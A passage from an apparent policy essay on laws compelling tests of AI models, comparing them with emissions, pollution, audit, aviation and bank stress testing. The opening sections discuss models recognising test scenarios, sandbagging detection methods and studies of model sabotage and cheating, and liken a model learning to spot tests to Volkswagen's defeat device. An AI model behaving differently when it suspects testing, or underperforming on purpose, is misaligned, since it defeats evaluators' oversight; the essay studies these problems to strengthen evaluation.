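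The missing measurement would not be hard to make. Li and colleagues' publicly released tool works with any test written for Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. An institute could give a new model its old scenarios and a fresh set of similar difficulty, and compare how test-like each set appeared. If the old set became easier to recognise with every release, the institute would know when to retire it. Li and colleagues want testers to routinely report awareness scores alongside their results. A statute could require this without prescribing which scenarios to use.

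### What testers would need from a law

Some of the remedies in these experiments don't require a company's cooperation, so a duty to grant access would add little to them. AISI improved its simulation by studying how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers, which it could do as an ordinary customer, and by using its own staff's records.

Developers have given AISI uneven access to their models' reasoning. AISI had the full reasoning of the Claude models in its first sabotage tests but not that of GPT-5, and in its study of cheating it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It therefore could not tell whether OpenAI's models suspected they were being tested less often than Anthropic's did, or whether their suspicions were just harder to see. A law requiring every developer to give the same access would make those comparisons possible, even if it did not make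 any single test deeper than the best voluntary ones.

The strongest method in the sandbagging contest requires extra training of the model, and several others require access to its internal activity. S. 5061 would allow both, since an agency with the weights and the software to run them can train the model and inspect it. Although the bill otherwise requires little, this is more access than testers often get by agreement. If a law required only that testers be able to query the model, they would be limited to the methods that performed worst in the contest.

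Realistic records of use are the hardest to obtain. AISI had only its own employees' coding sessions, and Li and colleagues relied on public collections that probably don't match any one company's real traffic. Developers have far better material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. S. 5061 does not require developers to share such records, and a duty to hand over customers' conversations would raise serious privacy objections. A legislature could instead require developers to run an agency's test on their own records and report the results, but the agency would have to trust their account of what they ran.

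Even full access to those records would not entirely solve the problem for an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company has used it. Testers can take conversations with an older model and have the new one write the replies. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the models judging the results still responded to traces of the model that had written the earlier ones.

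## Compulsory tests in other industries

Governments have required tests of cars, factories and banks for decades, long enough for researchers to compare official results with independent measurements of the same thing. Nobody can yet do this for compulsory AI tests. In several of the other industries, one feature of a compulsory test changed, such as its consequences or who paid for it, and researchers could measure the effect on the test's accuracy. But none of these industries offers a clean comparison of compulsory and voluntary testing.

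### Volkswagen and the official driving test

In the United States, a manufacturer cannot legally sell a new car until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that the car meets emission limits. Certification relies mainly on laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected these test conditions. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, some from the 2009 model year.

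Official testers had missed Volkswagen's excess emissions for about five years when researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit that commissioned the study, had expected the diesels sold in America to do well.

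Volkswagen blamed the road results on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It admitted the cheating only when it became clear that the EPA and California would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Regulators' power to block sales gave Volkswagen a reason to cheat on emissions tests, but it also forced the company to admit the cheating after more than a year of stalling. If AISI found a similar discrepancy between an AI model's behavior in testing and in use, it could only ask the developer to explain.

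Road testing is only partly applicable to AI. A portable instrument measures nitrogen oxides equally well wherever the car is. Similarly, a developer's records of real use could show whether a model breaks its instructions more often with customers than in tests. The records would be much less useful for judging whether the model could help make a biological weapon, because hardly any customers ask it to. Another difference is that Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, so investigators could look for documents and witnesses. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company planning it.

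### Fuel figures that drifted from the truth

A compulsory test can lose much of its value without fraud on Volkswagen's scale. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares the official fuel consumption of European cars with what drivers actually used. The official figures came from a laboratory test that Europe had used for about a decade before 2007 to set consumer labels and enforce pollution limits. Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on the fuel result.

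In 2007 the EU announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. A car's emissions follow directly from its fuel consumption. The EU began enforcing the limits in 2012. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also tied car taxes to the emissions figures.

Reynaert and Sallee measured real fuel consumption using the records of a Dutch fuel-card company, which covered more than 250,000 drivers and 66 million visits to fuel stations between 2004 and 2015. Drivers entered their mileage at the pump, which made it possible to calculate fuel use per kilometre. Cars made before 2007 used slightly more fuel than their official figures, and the gap was fairly stable. By the 2014 models, real consumption averaged more than 50% above the official figures. The pattern was similar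 for all manufacturers. About 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

The laboratories were independent, but the manufacturers funded them. The rules let manufacturers take optional equipment off the test car, remove its side mirrors, tape over its seams and overinflate its tyres. They might also tune an engine to the test's exact sequence of speeds.

Most of the drivers had company cars and employers who paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But that was also true before 2007, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew so much with newer models.

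The test was already compulsory before 2007, but more money depended on the result afterwards, so the study is better evidence about high stakes than about compulsion. That fits the theory of muddled information. By the same reasoning, AI testing under S. 2938, which has no pass mark, would be closer to the European test before 2007 than after.

In 1998 European manufacturers voluntarily promised the European Commission that new cars would average 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, and they missed that target by about 14 grams. Under the binding limits, the official average fell from about 159 grams in 2007 to 123 in 2014. If 65% of that fall was false, the real reduction was about 13 grams instead of 36. The law made the official figures less accurate, but real emissions still fell.

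Customers may not help expose this sort of gaming. Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that buyers gain from it overall, even when it fools them, because manufacturers spend less on meeting the rules and charge lower prices. An AI developer's customers may be just as unlikely to complain.

Europe has since recovered some of the lost accuracy while keeping the tests compulsory. It introduced a stricter laboratory test and on-road emission tests in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to record the fuel they use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in their official figures. The fuel records came from the cars themselves, so manufacturers could no longer assume that nobody would compare the official figures with emissions on the road.

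### Cleaner air on monitored days

Economist Eric Zou's "Unwatched Pollution" (*American Economic Review*, 2021) examined air quality monitoring under the Clean Air Act. To save money, many American monitoring sites measured particles in the air only once every six days. The EPA published the schedule in advance, so people could prepare for the measurements.

Zou used satellite measurements to compare air quality around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Neither weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so any regular difference was likely to come from people responding to the schedule. Zou found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the difference was larger when an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that officials helped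 coordinate the reductions.

An average gap of 1.6% is small, but it could matter near a legal limit. Suppose the limit is 12 units and the monitored days average 11.9. If the other five days in each cycle are 1.6% worse, the true average is about 12.06, so the area officially passes despite exceeding the limit. The same gap would not change the result for an area that averages 8.

Measuring every day would have closed the gap, and an unpredictable schedule might have too, but better instruments would not have, because the monitors were already accurate. An AI developer can likewise prepare for a test that always comes three weeks before launch. The comparison is imperfect because a city can reduce pollution for a day and then return to normal, whereas a developer cannot easily remove a model's ability for three weeks and then restore it. The developer could more easily tighten its filters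 or watch the model's traffic more closely during the test. A legal right to test again at random after release would make these temporary measures harder to use, and comparing test days with other days, as the satellite data made possible for pollution, could help detect them.

### Auditors whom factories don't choose

Since 1996, a court order has required industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat to submit yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports, and published the results in 2013.

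Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and they randomly assigned about half to the new system. They chose the auditors for those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements at the same plants soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

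Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%, so the audits caught at most about 12% of violators. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

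Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. Someone who saw only the audit reports could easily have thought the new system had made pollution worse, because the readings in them were higher.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat checks or the new fee. But no plant in either group could decline its audit, so the experiment does show that results can be reported much more truthfully without making the test voluntary.

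This matters most for the House bill and Anthropic's draft, under which AI developers could pay their own auditors. Anthropic would require that payment not affect an evaluator's independence, but Gujarat's auditors could have made a similar promise. Paying auditors from a central fund would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The repeat checks would be harder to copy, because two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model if one is better at elicitation. A discrepancy would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't by itself prove that a report was false.

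The same four economists published a second experiment in 2018, in which the regulator doubled its own inspections at a random group of plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrated on plants it suspected of the worst pollution, and the researchers estimated that inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. For an AI institute with few staff, this is an argument against a law that spreads testing evenly over every model. It also limits the case for random testing, which works best alongside visits based on suspicion.

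### Reports that protect the person who makes them

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning to TWA.

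The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a reporting programme the next year. The FAA soon concluded that people would be more willing to report if someone else received the reports. NASA, the space agency, had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, so it took over the work. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

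NASA's analysts may call a reporter for details before they remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the name on it to the reporter. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that the mistake was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and that the person reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

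Mandatory reporting misses many of these events by design. Airlines and other operators must notify federal accident investigators of accidents and certain listed serious incidents. A pilot who misreads an instruction, notices in time and lands safely usually does not have to report it. The United crew's escape in 1974 was one such event.

Fear of punishment can also discourage people from reporting safety problems. In 1968 the FAA promised immunity to anyone who reported a near collision in the air, and it received more than 2,000 reports that year. When it withdrew the promise a few years later, the number of reports fell sharply, and a sudden drop in near collisions is unlikely to explain the change.

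Denmark later combined protection with compulsion in a 2001 law that required aviation staff to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential and protected people who reported their own mistakes. The law also made it an offence to fail to report an incident or to leak a report. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's account of the reform, Danish air traffic control received about 980 reports in the first year, up from fewer than 200 the year before. The increase shows that people will talk under a legal duty if they are not incriminating themselves, though it doesn't prove that each report was useful.

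NASA does not verify most of the American reports, and it warns that they cannot show how often something happens. People also choose what to report, and a pilot who suspects that radar has already recorded a mistake has an extra reason to report it.

An AI version would also have more trouble keeping reports anonymous. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only about five frontier developers, so a detailed account of an odd failure might identify the company even without a name. The protection would also have to cover engineers as well as their employers, since the aviation system works largely because individuals know they are safe. A law could still easily separate the two roles, with one body testing models and enforcing the rules and another receiving engineers' reports and passing on only the technical lesson. This would preserve some of the informal help that a legal duty might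 otherwise discourage.

### The Federal Reserve's published exam

US bank regulators have argued for years over how much of a compulsory stress test to reveal. In the test, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital, the part of its funding that can absorb losses. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was at the Treasury in 2009. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he recalled that the government first used these tests that year as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence in the banks.

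Congress made the tests compulsory in 2010. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), they apply to banking companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and 21 statistical models produce the results. Since 2020 each bank's result has helped to set the capital it must hold:

required buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends

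Suppose a bank's capital starts at 12% of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 9% in the imagined recession, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%. If the bank had $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, making the projected fall half a percentage point smaller would reduce the capital it needs by $5 billion.

Keeping the models secret and disclosing them both have drawbacks. Banks that cannot see the models have trouble planning and cannot find mistakes in them. Hintze (2026) traced the recent reforms to a 2024 lawsuit in which banks complained that opaque models gave volatile results. But a bank that can see the equations can look for assets whose risk the models underestimate.

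Banks appear to adjust to the tests even when the models are secret. Marcia Millon Cornett, Kristina Minnick, Patrick Schorno and Hassan Tehranian found in 2020 that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when a stress test started, and that the improvement then reversed. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that one year's projected losses were a good guide to the next year's, even though the hypothetical recession had changed. Predictable results make the tests easier to prepare for, but they don't prove gaming, since a bank's business may change little in a year.

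A published test can also go out of date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac back much of the American mortgage market, and before the financial crisis their regulator published its stress-test model in a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen showed in 2015 that the regulator had not updated the model's estimates as the mortgage market changed, and had tested for too mild a fall in house prices. The companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008.

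In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full, including their equations and coefficients, and to invite comments every year on the scenarios and important changes to the models. It argued that outside experts would improve the models, banks could plan better and investors would understand the results. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, replied that banks would shift towards risks that the models underestimated and use temporary hedges to look safer. He noted that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

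Barr also expected banks to object to models that were too harsh and ignore those that were too lenient, so their comments would push the models toward leniency. An AI developer would have the same incentive to search for errors in a score that made its model look dangerous. Barr estimated that three groups of model changes would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, partly because the new model would rely on the banks' own estimates.

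One part of the proposal would limit gaming. The test would use each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 30 September, and the Federal Reserve would publish the scenarios only after that date, so a bank could study the scenarios but not change the balance sheet they applied to. AI testers could do something similar if, before announcing any tasks, they had the developer deposit the model's weights, or at least a digital fingerprint of them. The developer could still prepare for familiar kinds of task, just as a bank could still exploit the published equations.

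The argument delayed the use of new results. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the banks' existing buffers while it sought public comment on the models. Barr (2026) wrote in his dissent, published in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, that public comment would make the tests stagnate and that this was already happening. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell less in that June's test than in any year since 2020. The banks may have become stronger, but Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier ones, so the result is hard to interpret.

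The Federal Reserve (2026) approved the final rules for its bank stress tests by six votes to one on 29 September, with Barr against. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that it will invite comments on scenarios and models each year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍 added in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that averaging will start in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the worse result will count.

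Averaging results over two years halves both the immediate reward for manipulating any one test and the immediate effect of an accurate warning. That may be acceptable for a bank whose business changes slowly, but an AI model may be out of date within months, so averaging a developer's results this way would be of little use.

Barr had proposed a different solution, which was to separate capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would still have to take the test, but they would have less to gain from a flattering score, and supervisors could change the scenarios more freely. Of the arrangements in this debate, this is the closest to an AI law that compels testing but does not let one result decide a launch. The proposal's weakness is that supervisors would need another basis for the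 capital requirement, and banks would dispute that instead.

### What compulsory tests still revealed

These cases may be a biased sample, because economists look for gaming where they suspect it, journalists report scandals, and a test that works attracts less attention from either. The cases show how compulsory tests can go wrong, but not how often they do. It is also unfair to compare a flawed test only with a perfect one, because the realistic alternative may have been no test.

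Before federal limits on car emissions, American manufacturers had an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay the technology, and they settled without admitting guilt. The EPA estimates that new cars now emit 98–99% less of most common pollutants than cars of the 1960s did. Volkswagen's fraud was serious, but it took place within a system that had made most cars far cleaner, and testers exposed it by comparing the cars' emissions on the road with an official limit.

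The gap Zou found in air monitoring is small compared with the changes the monitors recorded. Average levels of fine particles in the United States fell by about 40% between 2000 and 2020, according to the EPA. An error of a percent or two could hide a violation in a particular place but would not explain a decline of that size.

The first bank stress test covered 19 companies and found that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. Investors already knew the banks were in trouble, but they had no comparable estimates of each bank's losses. Investors also learned from later tests. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner reported in 2017 that bank share prices moved more and trading volume was higher than usual when results came out, especially for riskier banks. Two of the three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but share prices are public, so other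 researchers can check the finding.

Supervisors learn things from the tests that investors do not see. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, wrote that annual tests had let supervisors raise vulnerabilities with banks well before these became serious. Cook voted for the final reforms, so people who opposed changing the tests were not the only ones to praise them. The tests also depend on compulsory reports, which the Federal Reserve estimated would take 35 companies about 758,000 hours a year, or roughly the work of 11 full-time employees at each company.

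Gujarat's original audits are the hardest to defend, since they missed most violations and gave dishonest plants an official document that made them look compliant. If the regulator believed those audits, it might have been better off with none.

Medicine offers examples of successful compulsory testing. Until 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress then required evidence of effectiveness, including for drugs approved since 1938. By 1984, officials had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 (about 30%) ineffective. Companies had sold many of these for years while outsiders did not know whether they worked, and some of the companies probably did not know either.

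A later rule, in force from 2000, required researchers in many American drug trials to register publicly what they planned to measure, which made the results harder to present selectively. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large government-funded heart trials published before and after that year. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 later ones. The sample is small and other things also changed, but the most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer choose their main measure after seeing the results. AI developers could also register their planned tests before they know which ones will look good.

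A government could learn a good deal from even a poor compulsory test of cars in the 1960s or drugs before 1962, because it had so little information to begin with. Britain and the United States already learn a lot about AI models by agreement, so a compulsory AI test would have to be better to add much to what they know.
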